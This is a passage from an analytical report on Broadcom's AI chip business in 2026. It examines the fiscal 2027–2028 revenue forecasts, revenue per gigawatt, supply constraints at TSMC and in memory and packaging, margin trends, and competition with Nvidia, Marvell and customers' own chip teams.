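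Thuener also said Broadcom does not intend to update the two forecasts every quarter, so it may leave them unchanged on 9 December. Its revenue guidance for the first quarter of fiscal 2027 will still be a useful check. On the steady path, the guidance would be about $24 billion. A much lower figure would mean Broadcom expects most of the year's sales to come late, when a delay of a few weeks could push them into fiscal 2028.

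### Earnings and the share price

Tan said in September that Broadcom was "very much on target" to earn more than $30 a share in fiscal 2028. He presumably meant the company's adjusted earnings, which leave out share-based pay and some costs of past acquisitions.

The target is consistent with the revenue forecast. The forecast $230 billion of AI revenue plus about $52 billion from software and other chips makes $282 billion. Broadcom (2026) reported adjusted net income of $16.4 billion on revenue of $29.6 billion for the summer quarter, a margin of about 55%. At that margin, $282 billion of revenue would produce $156 billion of adjusted net income, or nearly $32 for each of Broadcom's 4.94 billion shares. The target therefore leaves only a little room for a lower margin.

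Broadcom's shares ended extended trading down 0.82% after the September forecasts, according to INDmoney (2026). CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* puts them at about $360 that evening. INDmoney attributes the reaction to a surprise that was not large enough to settle doubts about margins, execution and valuation.

Expectations were probably already higher than Tan's public numbers. Sur's question in June implied much more than $115 billion for fiscal 2027, and CRN reports that some analysts found the new forecast conservative. Tan joked on the call that analysts would respond to any number he gave with a bigger one. But a fall of less than 1% is too small to show in any detail what investors thought.

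The shares fell further during the autumn, closing at $327.08 in the last session before 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026). That was about 9% below their price on the evening of the September results and only about 4% above their price before the April filing. In *Prediction*, Jadeja (2026) links the decline to a report that Google is trimming its AI chip shipments.

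A modest cut in Google's orders might not reduce Broadcom's revenue in fiscal 2027. Anthropic uses the same TPUs, and Tan says he has more demand than supply, so Broadcom could redirect some of the chips to Anthropic, though it would then depend more on Anthropic. A cut would do more damage in fiscal 2028, when Tan expects Google's orders to grow alongside Anthropic's much larger ones.

At $327, the shares cost about 11 times the $30 a share that Tan is promising Broadcom will earn in fiscal 2028, and about 25 times the summer quarter's earnings at an annual rate. Investors would probably pay more if they were confident that Broadcom would reach $30 and that earnings would hold up afterwards. The price suggests that they doubt at least one of these, though it can't show which.

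### Thirty gigawatts and two prices

Of the 30 gigawatts that Rasgon counted on the September call, roughly 10 are for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Dividing Broadcom's forecast for each year by that year's total gives $11.5 billion per gigawatt in both years, which Tan did not dispute.

Later in the same call, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how revenue per gigawatt would change with new generations of chips. Tan replied that the value of what Broadcom supplies would stay at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. Newer chips cost more, he said, but each uses more power, so a gigawatt can power fewer of them.

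The two answers are hard to reconcile. The table shows how much capacity the forecasts would cover at different prices. The price of $14 billion per gigawatt comes from dividing the reported $18 billion for OpenAI's first phase by 1.3 gigawatts, assuming that the $18 billion covers only Broadcom's products.

| Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt | Capacity covered by $115 billion in fiscal 2027 | Capacity covered by $345 billion over two years | Revenue from all 30 gigawatts |
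|---|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion (Rasgon) | 10 GW | 30 GW | $345 billion |
| About $14 billion (OpenAI's first phase) | 8 GW | 25 GW | $415 billion |
| $20 billion (Tan's lower figure) | 6 GW | 17 GW | $600 billion |
| $30 billion (Tan's upper figure) | 4 GW | 12 GW | $900 billion |

Tan's range does not fit his account of 2027. At $20 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts and OpenAI's 1.3 would bring in $126 billion. That exceeds Broadcom's AI forecast for the year, even without counting sales to Google, which Tan expects to buy tens of billions of dollars of TPUs annually.

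Rasgon's figure has weaknesses too. Tan has given Google's plans in dollars, not gigawatts, so any count of 30 gigawatts includes an estimate for Google. Rasgon also divided all of Broadcom's AI revenue by the capacity of its six XPU customers, although other companies buy its switches for GPU clusters. If, hypothetically, a third of networking revenue came from those companies, Broadcom would earn about $10.5 billion per gigawatt from the six.

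### "Will" or "won't"

One transcript of Tan's answer to Rasgon also contains an error. In StatementDog's version, he is highly confident that Broadcom "won't ship $350 billion" of AI semiconductors to these customers over the next two years, but CRN quotes him as saying "we will ship $350 billion".

CRN's version is almost certainly right. Tan had just added his forecasts of $115 billion and $230 billion and rounded the total up to $350 billion. It would make no sense for him to then say he was confident Broadcom would miss that total. He next said that the forecast does not require customers to deploy all 30 gigawatts within the period, which follows naturally from "will" but not from "won't".

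StatementDog's transcript has other mishearings besides "very robust GPUs", including "literary production" where Tan was evidently talking about preparing a data centre for use. The Chinese translation beneath the English repeats the "won't", so it doesn't independently support that reading.

With that word corrected, Tan's answer is fairly clear. He thinks customers want 30 gigawatts over two years and expects "somewhat less" to go into use, but he is confident of roughly $350 billion in sales. He cautiously based the forecast on only part of the 30 gigawatts.

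### Which explanation fits?

**Late sites** are the reason Tan himself gave. He said Broadcom checks customers' progress on land, power and buildings before it includes a sale in the forecast. But for the $20 billion to $30 billion range to be right, Broadcom would have to be leaving out 13 to 18 of the 30 gigawatts, or about half, which is far more than "somewhat less" implies.

Some delay is still likely. In June, Tan described Anthropic's 5 gigawatts as only "beginning in 2027". If that wording was more accurate than his September forecast, a gigawatt or two could easily slip to 2028, and some of the capacity planned for 2028 could slip to 2029.

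Tan told Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley that Broadcom tries to be conservative. Its quarterly results this year support that only slightly, because they beat its AI guidance by 1% to 4%.

His longer-range figures have been more conservative. In December 2025 he described a backlog of $73 billion for the next 18 months as a minimum. If Broadcom follows the steady path to $115 billion, its AI revenue over those 18 months will be about $109 billion, about 50% more than the backlog. But a backlog includes only orders already placed, whereas the new forecasts are estimates of total sales, so the forecasts should be closer to the final result.

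Supply also limits how far revenue could exceed a cautious forecast. Tan said that Broadcom had secured enough supply for revenue of $115 billion and then $230 billion. Even if customers wanted $600 billion of products, Broadcom could not sell that much without much more supply. And if it had arranged supply for only half of its customers' plans, Tan would have had little basis for saying he had "clear line of sight to deliver" 10 gigawatts to Anthropic in 2028.

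Customers usually plan by calendar year, while Broadcom's fiscal 2027 and 2028 run from November 2026 to October 2028. If the 30 gigawatts are for calendar 2027 and 2028, Broadcom's forecast leaves out the last two months of 2028 and includes the last two months of 2026, when customers were installing much less.

Spread evenly, 20 gigawatts a year is about 3.3 gigawatts every two months. Based on Broadcom's revenue, customers were probably adding about 1 gigawatt every two months at the end of 2026. The difference would reduce the 30 gigawatts to between 27 and 28 and raise Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt from $11.5 billion to about $12.5 billion.

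Even that small adjustment may be too large. Because Broadcom books sales on delivery, its revenue for fiscal 2028 should include chips that go into operation after October. Some of the gigawatt figures may also already be for fiscal years. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen described Anthropic's 10 gigawatts and OpenAI's 5 as plans for fiscal 2028, and neither Tan nor Thuener corrected him.

Different definitions of "gigawatt" and "content" could explain most of the gap, because companies use both terms loosely. Anthropic's first orders, for complete racks, came to about $21 billion per gigawatt, which is within Tan's range. But Broadcom would have to sell racks to nearly all its customers to earn that much per gigawatt on 30 gigawatts, and its forecast would then be far too low.

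Tan may instead have been counting only the accelerators' power. OpenAI's Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, and its share of the rack and servers brings the total to about 1,250 watts. OpenAI's first phase has roughly one million accelerators, so $18 billion comes to about $17,300 for each, including its share of Broadcom's networking.

A gigawatt of complete racks holds 800,000 of these accelerators, worth about $14 billion to Broadcom, but if the gigawatt counts only the accelerators' own power, it covers about 1.4 million of them, worth nearly $25 billion. The same hardware at the same price can therefore give a figure close to Rasgon's or one in the middle of Tan's range, depending on which power is counted.

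Tan did not say which measure he was using, so this is only a possible explanation. It fits his answer to Rakesh, in which he talked about the power of each chip rather than that of a rack or data centre. But it rests on a press report about one customer, and the proportions may differ for TPUs, which make up most of the planned capacity.

Multiplying Tan's $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt by 30 gigawatts gives $600 billion to $900 billion, which is too high an estimate of Broadcom's revenue. If Broadcom earned the OpenAI price on every gigawatt, its two-year forecast would cover about 25 gigawatts, a reasonable reading of "somewhat less" than 30. The other 5 gigawatts would be worth about $70 billion, which Broadcom could earn in fiscal 2029 if the sites are late, or sooner if customers and suppliers are ready.

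## Supply, building sites and profit margins

Broadcom can deliver a custom AI chip only when it has every part, so the scarcest part limits how many it can ship. In a hypothetical case, Broadcom has silicon for 100 accelerators, memory for 90 and substrates for 80, and its customer has a building with power for 70. Broadcom can ship 80 accelerators and count them as revenue, but the customer can switch on only 70.

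On the September call, Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Tan which constraint was the largest. Tan wouldn't name one, saying each could become the bottleneck at a different time. He added that he was glad to have only six customers to deal with (StatementDog's transcript).

### Wafers

TSMC makes nearly all of Broadcom's wafers and was short of capacity throughout 2026. In June its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand "has outstripped what we can supply", as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. On 15 October TSMC said that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for customers' finances and electricity, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. On 23 November DIGITIMES (2026) reported that TSMC's advanced processes were still in short supply.

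TSMC had a reason to sound confident in October, because investors were selling Asian chip shares over doubts about AI spending. But it also plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, and considerably more over 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. It left the 2026 budget unchanged even as it raised its sales growth forecast to 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

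Much of the new capacity will arrive too late for Broadcom's fiscal 2027. The production dates in the table come from 张's *台积电法说会*. The last column assumes about six months to make the wafers, package the chips and deliver them.

| New factory for TSMC's 3-nanometre process | Start of volume production | Earliest likely effect on Broadcom's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | Second half of fiscal 2027 |
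| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 | Fiscal 2028 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 | Second half of fiscal 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 | Late fiscal 2028 or fiscal 2029 |

TSMC is also converting older equipment to the 3-nanometre process and expects to more than double its annual capacity for the newer 2-nanometre family in 2027. Broadcom has to compete for all of this capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who say that Nvidia and Apple still take most of TSMC's advanced capacity and that Amazon's chip unit has recently won more of it.

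Tan told analysts in June that Broadcom had secured its wafers and HBM for 2026 and 2027 and was working on 2028 and 2029, according to AllMind's transcript. By September he said it had secured enough for the 2028 forecast too.

By May, Broadcom had committed to buy $128.1 billion of goods. This is about what it would need to produce the $345 billion of AI revenue in the two-year forecast, although some of the commitments are for other products. Producing that revenue would cost about $114 billion at the chip division's summer gross margin of 67%, or $138 billion if AI products had a gross margin of only 60%. Broadcom has not disclosed what its suppliers would owe if they delivered late.

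### Memory, substrates and packaging

**High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. On TSMC's October call, the analyst Laura Chen listed HBM, substrates, packaging and lasers among the parts that could limit the supply of AI chips. Broadcom says the supply it has secured includes HBM, but it has not named the suppliers or the price. It will need more HBM because it will supply more chips and because Google's TPU 8i carries more memory than Ironwood does.

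**Substrates.** Specialists such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan build substrate boards in layers, separated by an insulating film called ABF. Tan said in September that substrate supply problems had led Broadcom to build its own capacity in Singapore, apparently with a partner. The plant is due to start up in fiscal 2027, and he expects it to relieve "a key part of our supply bottlenecks". Charlie Kawwas said production would begin shortly.

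Broadcom hasn't disclosed how many substrates the plant will make. New plants usually start slowly, and customers have to test the substrates before putting expensive chips on them, so the plant will probably do more to help meet the 2028 forecast than the 2027 one.

**Packaging.** TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It connects the processor and memory through an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that sits on top of the substrate. In July, Wei described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Outside packaging companies are expanding to help, but some have raised their prices (Chen, 2026, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*).

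TSMC is adding capacity of its own. Chen (2026) relayed market talk in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that output would reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, and wrote that equipment makers needed seven to nine months to fill an order. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put the wait at eight months. A machine that TSMC ordered that month would arrive in June 2027, less than five months before the end of Broadcom's fiscal year.

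The number of chips TSMC can package is growing more slowly than the number of wafers, because the packages are getting larger. TSMC now makes packages five times the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once, and is developing packages nine and fourteen times that area. Moving from five to nine requires 80% more interposer area per package.

The Singapore plant may not ease this shortage. Tan described it as a packaging plant in December 2025, but when Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked in September whether any XPU customer would use it in place of CoWoS, Tan talked only about substrates.

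### Lasers and server memory

Copper cables work over short distances, but longer links at these speeds need optical fibre, and every optical link needs a laser. Broadcom makes several kinds, including some that switch their light on and off to carry data and others that shine steadily while a separate chip adds the signal. Many use indium phosphide, which needs its own production lines.

Tan said demand for lasers was "fast surpassing supply". Broadcom sells lasers to other companies, so it can profit from the shortage, but the shortage could also delay data centres that have already received its XPUs. Kawwas said the company was more than tripling its laser capacity in the United States and Singapore from a year earlier, and would add much more over the next two years.

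The Singapore plant and the laser factories help explain why Broadcom's capital spending is rising. It spent $231 million in the spring quarter and $532 million in the summer, and expected to spend $1.4 billion in the autumn. The autumn figure is about six times the spring one, but only 4% of expected revenue. Broadcom leaves most of the heavy investment to TSMC and the memory makers. This keeps its costs down but makes it dependent on their plans.

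Broadcom can do little about the shortage of memory for the ordinary servers that work alongside XPUs. Customers generally have to find this memory themselves. The companies that make HBM also make this memory, and the two compete for factory space. CRN reports that the shortage can delay the installation of Broadcom's products. Its statement that Broadcom doesn't supply memory is too broad, since the XPUs come with HBM in the package.

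### When the building is late

The last requirements are a site, an electricity connection and a finished building, which data-centre operators call "land, power and shell". Tan said these determine exactly when a customer can start using its chips.

If a building falls behind schedule after the chips have arrived, Broadcom keeps the revenue and the customer's equipment sits idle. If chips lose 30% of their value a year, an illustrative rate, $10 billion of chips would lose about $850 million during a three-month wait. A customer that sees the delay coming therefore has good reason to ask for later delivery. Broadcom would then have to hold parts it had already bought, and the revenue would move to a later quarter.

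Leasing could make this more likely, because the SPV in Anthropic's June lease borrows in instalments. A late building could delay the money for Broadcom's chips as well as the start of Anthropic's rent.

Broadcom showed no sign of excess inventory by August. In May it held $4.3 billion of inventory, or 86 days' worth, up from 68 days a quarter earlier, and said it was preparing for higher sales. In August it held $4.5 billion, but sales had grown so much that this was only about 60 days of the chip division's costs. Customers could still be holding unused chips, which Broadcom's accounts would not show.

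The risk is greater in fiscal 2027. In June, Tan agreed with Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein that 2027 shipments would be weighted towards the second half, which leaves less time to make up for a late site before the fiscal year ends.

Wei said that TSMC had also sent its own teams to examine construction and electricity supplies at US data centres, and that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has reason to check carefully because it would be left with idle factories if the demand did not materialise. But Wei's assurance applies more to Google than to Anthropic and OpenAI, which rely on partners for many of their sites and account for about 70% of the capacity that Broadcom's customers plan.

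### Why gross margin is falling

Broadcom's gross margin is lower than it was a year ago, but its operating margin, which also subtracts research and running costs, is about the same. The running-cost column in the table is the difference between these two company-wide margins. The chip division's margin for autumn 2026 is an estimate that assumes software keeps its summer gross margin of 94%.

| Quarter | Gross margin | Chip division's gross margin | Research and running costs, as a share of revenue | Operating margin |
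|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 78% | 68% | 12% | 66% |
| Spring 2026 | 77.1% | About 70% | 9.8% | 67.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 75% | About 67% | 7.1% | 67.9% |
| Autumn 2026 (guidance) | 73% | About 66% | 7% | 66% |

Thuener first gave the chip division's summer margin as 76%, then corrected it to 67% later in the call. The margin could not have been 76%, because combined with software's margin that would have made the company-wide margin about 81%.

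In June, Kirsten Spears, then chief financial officer, attributed the expected decline in gross margin to chips growing faster than software. Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank suspected this was only part of the explanation, and the summer results support him. Software's share of revenue fell from 32% to 30%, which accounts for only about 0.6 points of the 2.1-percentage-point drop in gross margin. Most of the rest came from a lower margin within the chip division.

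Spears told Seymore that TPUs earn lower margins than Broadcom's other chips, while AI networking has "very rich margins". XPUs' share of AI revenue rose by about 12 percentage points in the summer. Tan insisted that chip margins were structurally stable, which may be true of each product separately. He also ruled out complete racks as a cause, saying Broadcom was now selling only chips.

More expensive memory lowers Broadcom's gross margin in the same way as rack parts bought from other suppliers. If memory adds $10 to both the cost and the price of a $100 XPU, Broadcom still earns $67 in gross profit, but its margin falls from 67% to 61%.

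### How operating margin has held up

Broadcom has to buy wafers and memory for every extra chip it sells, but it doesn't have to design the chip again. Research spending can therefore grow much more slowly than revenue. In a hypothetical example, revenue doubles each year, gross margin falls by three percentage points and operating expenses rise by 40%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
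| Revenue | $100 | $200 | $400 |
| Cost of goods | $25 | $56 | $124 |
| Gross margin | 75% | 72% | 69% |
| Research and running costs | $10 | $14 | $20 |
| Operating profit | $65 | $130 | $256 |
| Operating margin | 65% | 65% | 64% |

In the second year, running costs fall from 10% of revenue to 7%, which fully offsets the lower gross margin. In the third year, they fall only to 5%, and operating margin starts to fall. Each doubling of revenue helps less than the one before because running costs are already a smaller share of revenue.

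Broadcom may be close to this point. Its revenue grew by a third between the spring and summer quarters, while running costs fell from $2.2 billion to $2.1 billion. Its guidance for the autumn implies running costs of about $2.4 billion, nearly the same share of revenue as in the summer. Gross margin and operating margin would then both fall by about two percentage points. Broadcom may do slightly better, since it beat its summer guidance for both margins by about a point.

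Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked in September how XPUs and more expensive memory would affect gross margin in 2027 and 2028. Thuener replied that Broadcom forecasts margins only one quarter at a time. Tan told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" and look at operating margin, which he expects Broadcom to sustain.

The table tests that expectation for fiscal 2028, using Broadcom's AI forecast. It assumes that sales of software and other chips stay at their autumn rate and that running costs grow by 22% a year, as the chip division's did in the summer. Running costs would then reach about $13 billion, or just under 5% of revenue. Earnings are after interest on Broadcom's current debt and tax at 16%.

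| Chip division's gross margin in fiscal 2028 | Company gross margin | Operating margin | Adjusted earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% (implied for autumn 2026) | 69% | 65% | $30.60 |
| 63% | 67% | 62% | $29.40 |
| 60% | 64% | 59% | $28.10 |

On these assumptions, the effect runs out by fiscal 2028. Running costs fall by about two percentage points as a share of revenue, but software's shrinking share of revenue alone lowers gross margin by more than three points. Tan could still keep operating margin near 65% if the chip division's gross margin held at 66%. If operating margin fell much below 65%, Broadcom would miss his target of earning more than $30 a share, even with $230 billion of AI revenue.

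The chip division's margin could hold steady. Tan expects networking to grow as fast as XPUs, so the division's sales may not shift much further toward lower-margin XPUs. But the margin could also fall, because Broadcom's other chips will shrink from about a fifth of the division's revenue to 7%, and each new XPU may carry more memory.

Tan is right that shareholders gain more from higher profits than from a high margin. Broadcom's gross profit rose from about $17 billion in the spring to $22 billion in the summer, even as its gross margin fell. But gross margin also reflects how much Broadcom must spend on parts before a customer pays, and therefore how much it could lose on a cancelled custom chip. If sales fell, running costs would take a larger share of revenue again, because Broadcom could not quickly cut research on next-generation chips without putting later orders at risk.

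## Broadcom among the suppliers of AI chips

Broadcom's AI revenue is growing faster than Nvidia's but is only about a fifth as large. Broadcom also competes with other chip design companies, such as Marvell, and with its customers, who could do more of the work themselves.

### Revenue compared with Nvidia's

Nvidia's quarters end about a week before Broadcom's, so their results are easy to compare. Nvidia's figures for 2025 are calculated from the growth rates it reported in 2026, and Broadcom's latest figure is guidance.

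| Quarter | Broadcom's AI revenue | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Broadcom's as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | $5.2 billion | About $41 billion | 13% |
| Autumn 2025 | $6.5 billion | About $51 billion | 13% |
| Summer 2026 | $16.7 billion | $89.0 billion | 19% |
| Autumn 2026 | $21.7 billion (guidance) | $107.6 billion | 20% |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by $18.6 billion between the summer and autumn quarters, more than Broadcom's entire AI revenue for the summer. The summer figure for Nvidia comes from its *Quarterly Results* (2026), and Nvidia reported the autumn figure on 17 November.

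Nvidia's revenue also covers more of each system, because its Vera Rubin NVL72 is a complete rack, whereas Broadcom now sells mainly chips. Comparing the two companies' revenue therefore understates how much of the world's AI hardware runs on Broadcom's chips.

Nvidia expects total revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, in the quarter that ends in January. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia's $130 Billion Forecast Lifts U.S. Futures and Asian Stocks* (2026), that quarter has an extra week, and the forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. If data centres again bring in 93% of revenue, they will generate about $121 billion, or $112 billion over a normal thirteen weeks. Broadcom will give its own guidance for the period on 9 December. It would need $24 billion to be on a steady path to its fiscal 2027 forecast, which would again be about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre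 revenue.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double in its own fiscal 2028, but the two fiscal years overlap by only three months. On the steady path, Broadcom's AI revenue over Nvidia's fiscal 2028 would be about $132 billion, up about 80% from the previous twelve months. The two companies therefore expect similar growth for most of 2027. Broadcom would grow clearly faster only in 2028, the year for which its customers have signed the least.

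### Shares of the world's computing power

TPUs make up a larger share of computing power than of revenue. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power and Google's and Amazon's chips provided much of the rest. Google held more computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs.

Epoch compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU from 2022, and a chip that can do twice as many eight-bit calculations a second counts as two. The table adds up Epoch's estimates for chips shipped in the third quarter of 2024. The figures are two years old, but they show how the same shipments can produce very different shares.

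| Designer | Share of computing power | Share of estimated chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61% | 80% |
| Google | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 10% | 2% |
| AMD and Huawei | 16% | 11% |

Amazon's share of the cost is slightly too low because Epoch gives no price for its oldest chips.

Google's TPU v6e, new that quarter, had about 93% of the H100's speed by this measure. Epoch put the TPU's cost at about $4,000, compared with $25,000 for the H100. Nvidia's chip price has to cover its architecture and software work, and it also includes a large profit. Google pays its own architects and programmers, so their salaries aren't part of any chip supplier's revenue.

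Computing power is an imperfect measure too. Epoch AI warns that the conversion ignores differences in memory and software, so it suits training better than inference. Epoch's figures also leave out Meta's and Microsoft's own accelerators, though there are far fewer of these. Epoch works out unit counts largely from Nvidia's and Broadcom's revenue, so the counts also depend on its price estimates.

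More recent estimates suggest that TPUs are gaining share. Epoch's Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the summer quarter of 2026, up 65% from the spring. Their total computing power doubled to two million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are also faster. That is a tenth of the world's AI computing power as of May, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates at around 20 million H100-equivalents.

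Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly 5 million to 7 million H100-equivalents would have been added in the summer quarter, and Broadcom's TPUs would make up between a quarter and two-fifths of them. That rough estimate is well above Broadcom's share of its and Nvidia's combined summer AI revenue, which was 16%.

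### Nvidia's case against custom chips

Nvidia argues that a chip that can do everything is worth more than one built for a single customer. In November 2025, after reports that Meta might buy TPUs, it posted on X that it was a generation ahead and that only its platform runs every AI model. Its co-founder Jensen Huang had gone further in a talk at Stanford in March 2024, saying that competitors' chips would not be cheap enough even if they were free.

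Huang's claim has some basis because AI companies are short of electricity. Tan estimates that an AI lab can earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt. Chips that do 20% more work with the same power could earn the lab another $6 billion per gigawatt each year, or $30 billion over five years. That is more than the $28 billion difference between Rasgon's figures of $40 billion per gigawatt for competitors and $12 billion for Broadcom. A cheaper but less efficient chip could therefore cost a lab more in lost revenue than it saves.

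The same argument favours a custom chip that uses power efficiently, as OpenAI's Jalapeño did in the August tests. If those results hold up in full data centres, OpenAI has no reason to pay extra for Nvidia's chip to do that kind of work. But they are early results from one chip, so they don't support Tan's general claim in September that a chip designed for a customer's own language models "will outperform any GPU".

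Tan also says an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU, but Broadcom's lower profit margin probably explains only part of such a saving. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, a chip that costs $25 to make sells for $100. At the 67% margin of Broadcom's chip division, it would sell for about $76, and at 60% for about $63. The margin would have to fall to 50% for the price to halve. If Broadcom's margin on XPUs is higher than that, the rest of the saving has to come from XPUs being cheaper to make than GPUs that do the same work.

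Nvidia has a stronger case on software. Programmers have used its CUDA tools to write for its GPUs since 2007, so most AI software runs on those GPUs with little extra work. Burke (2026), in *Anthropic's Gigawatt-Scale TPU Deal with Broadcom Creates a Structural Advantage*, admires the TPU but concedes that Google's service still suits technically skilled early adopters who can supply their own engineers. Most companies, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, lack such engineers. AI tools that write kernels are shrinking Nvidia's software advantage, though they also make it easier for Broadcom's customers to move back to GPUs.

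So far, none of Broadcom's large XPU customers has stopped using Nvidia's chips. OpenAI and Meta still buy Nvidia GPUs, and Anthropic rents them from SpaceX. Custom chips can also save these companies money by giving them an alternative when they negotiate with Nvidia. SemiAnalysis argued in late 2025 that TPUs performed well enough for their price to benefit a buyer even before it used any. If Nvidia responds by cutting its prices, the savings that Broadcom promises will shrink.

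### Marvell and the other design houses

Marvell, an American chip company, offers much the same service as Broadcom and also sells networking and optical parts. It is much smaller, with data-centre revenue of about $1.5 billion in the quarter to 1 November 2025, compared with Broadcom's AI revenue of $6.5 billion. Two Taiwanese companies, Alchip and MediaTek, offer similar services, and MediaTek makes Google's TPU 8t.

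Marvell's experience with Amazon suggests that a long-term agreement gives a supplier limited protection. In December 2024 the two companies announced a five-year agreement that included custom AI chips. A year later, Cody Acree of the investment firm Benchmark told clients that Marvell had lost the next two generations of Amazon's Trainium accelerator to Alchip. Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, denied this. Broadcom's agreement with Google may be stronger, but its public terms also leave Google free to decide who develops each chip.

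Broadcom can also take work from Marvell. The Information reported in December 2025 that Microsoft, a Marvell customer, was discussing future custom chips with Broadcom. Tan has not named Microsoft as an XPU customer, and Microsoft's best-known role in Broadcom's plans is hosting OpenAI's chips.

Nvidia has made it easier for other design houses to compete with Broadcom. In May 2025 it introduced NVLink Fusion, which lets custom chips use the fast links inside Nvidia's racks, and named Marvell, MediaTek and Alchip among its first partners. Amazon has said that Trainium4 will support it. A customer that uses NVLink Fusion can design its own accelerator without buying Broadcom's scale-up switches.

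### Customers that do the work themselves

Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and uses its engineers to develop its Trainium AI chips. Amazon still hires outside companies for some of the physical design, but gives them narrower jobs than Google gives Broadcom. Epoch is fairly confident that Amazon received more than two million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025, so this approach can work on a large scale.

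Trainium2 was also cheap. Epoch estimates that it costs about $4,000 and is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, which comes to around $6,000 per H100-equivalent. The TPU v6e, which Google made with Broadcom, costs roughly $4,400 per H100-equivalent, so Trainium2 is over a third more expensive by this measure. Amazon's example shows that a buyer can manage without Broadcom's full service, but these estimates don't show that doing so saves money. The comparison is also limited because the two chips came out at different times and have different balances of memory and computing power.

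Broadcom's customers have taken smaller steps in this direction. Meta gained a chip team when it bought Rivos, but later laid off many of the engineers. Google could take over the physical design of TPUs one part at a time. Anthropic has only begun to look into designing its own chips, so for now it is more likely to switch to another supplier's chip than to replace Broadcom's engineers with its own.

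### How long a switch takes

The time needed depends on how much the customer changes.

| Change | Recent example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Run existing models on a different chip | OpenAI got three models it had not planned for working well on Jalapeño | Within two months |
| Develop a first chip with a design partner | OpenAI and Broadcom, from the start of design to most of the planned output | About three and a half years |
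| Develop a chip with a newly acquired team | Meta, from buying Rivos to large-scale production of Phoebe | About four years or more |

The first row leaves out the wait for hardware, which can be long during a shortage. Google could change partners faster than the second row suggests, because it already has an architecture and software. It can also try a new partner on one chip while Broadcom makes another, as it did with the eighth generation, so a delay wouldn't leave Google without a new TPU.

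Delays now do Google more harm than they used to. Peddie (2026), in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*, writes that the company has gone from a new TPU every two years to two in one year, and that its infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, expects the pace to increase.

If Google spends $30 billion a year on TPUs, a new partner that eliminated the 15% to 20% markup Counterpoint attributes to Broadcom would save it about $4 billion to $5 billion a year. But if that partner delivered six months late, Google would spend $15 billion on the old chip in the meantime. If the new chip did 80% more work per dollar, the largest gain Google claims for TPU 8i, the same computing power would have cost $8.3 billion. The delay would therefore cost Google $6.7 billion, well over a year of savings.

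That calculation supports Tan's emphasis on speed, but it assumes that each chip is a large improvement on the last and that the partner is late. If the improvement were 20%, the delay would cost Google $2.5 billion, which it would recover in less than eight months.

### Hard to match, but easy to squeeze?

Tan called Broadcom's circuit designs, packaging and speed to production "very deep moats" on the September call that StatementDog transcribed. Broadcom's record supports him, since OpenAI chose it for a first chip and has already started on two more with it, and Google continues to use it even though MediaTek is available. But MediaTek also got a working TPU into production on its first attempt, so a capable competitor can overcome these advantages.

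Broadcom's access to TSMC may be as hard to match as its engineering. Burke estimates that Broadcom will account for about a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2026. He calculates that a tenth of TSMC's most advanced capacity in 2030, or 50,000 wafers a month, would make enough chips for 12 to 13 gigawatts a year. But Broadcom's customers are planning about 20 gigawatts for 2028, which would take 80,000 wafers a month at Burke's rate of 48 wafers per megawatt. Unless XPUs need fewer wafers than the GPUs on which he bases that rate, Broadcom will need a considerably larger share of TSMC's capacity.

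Customers have the most bargaining power before they award a design, when Broadcom, MediaTek and others are competing for it. After tape-out, power shifts to Broadcom because starting again would set the customer back years. Customers regain power if demand falls while Broadcom holds unsold custom parts. Google can negotiate especially often because it develops new TPUs so frequently.

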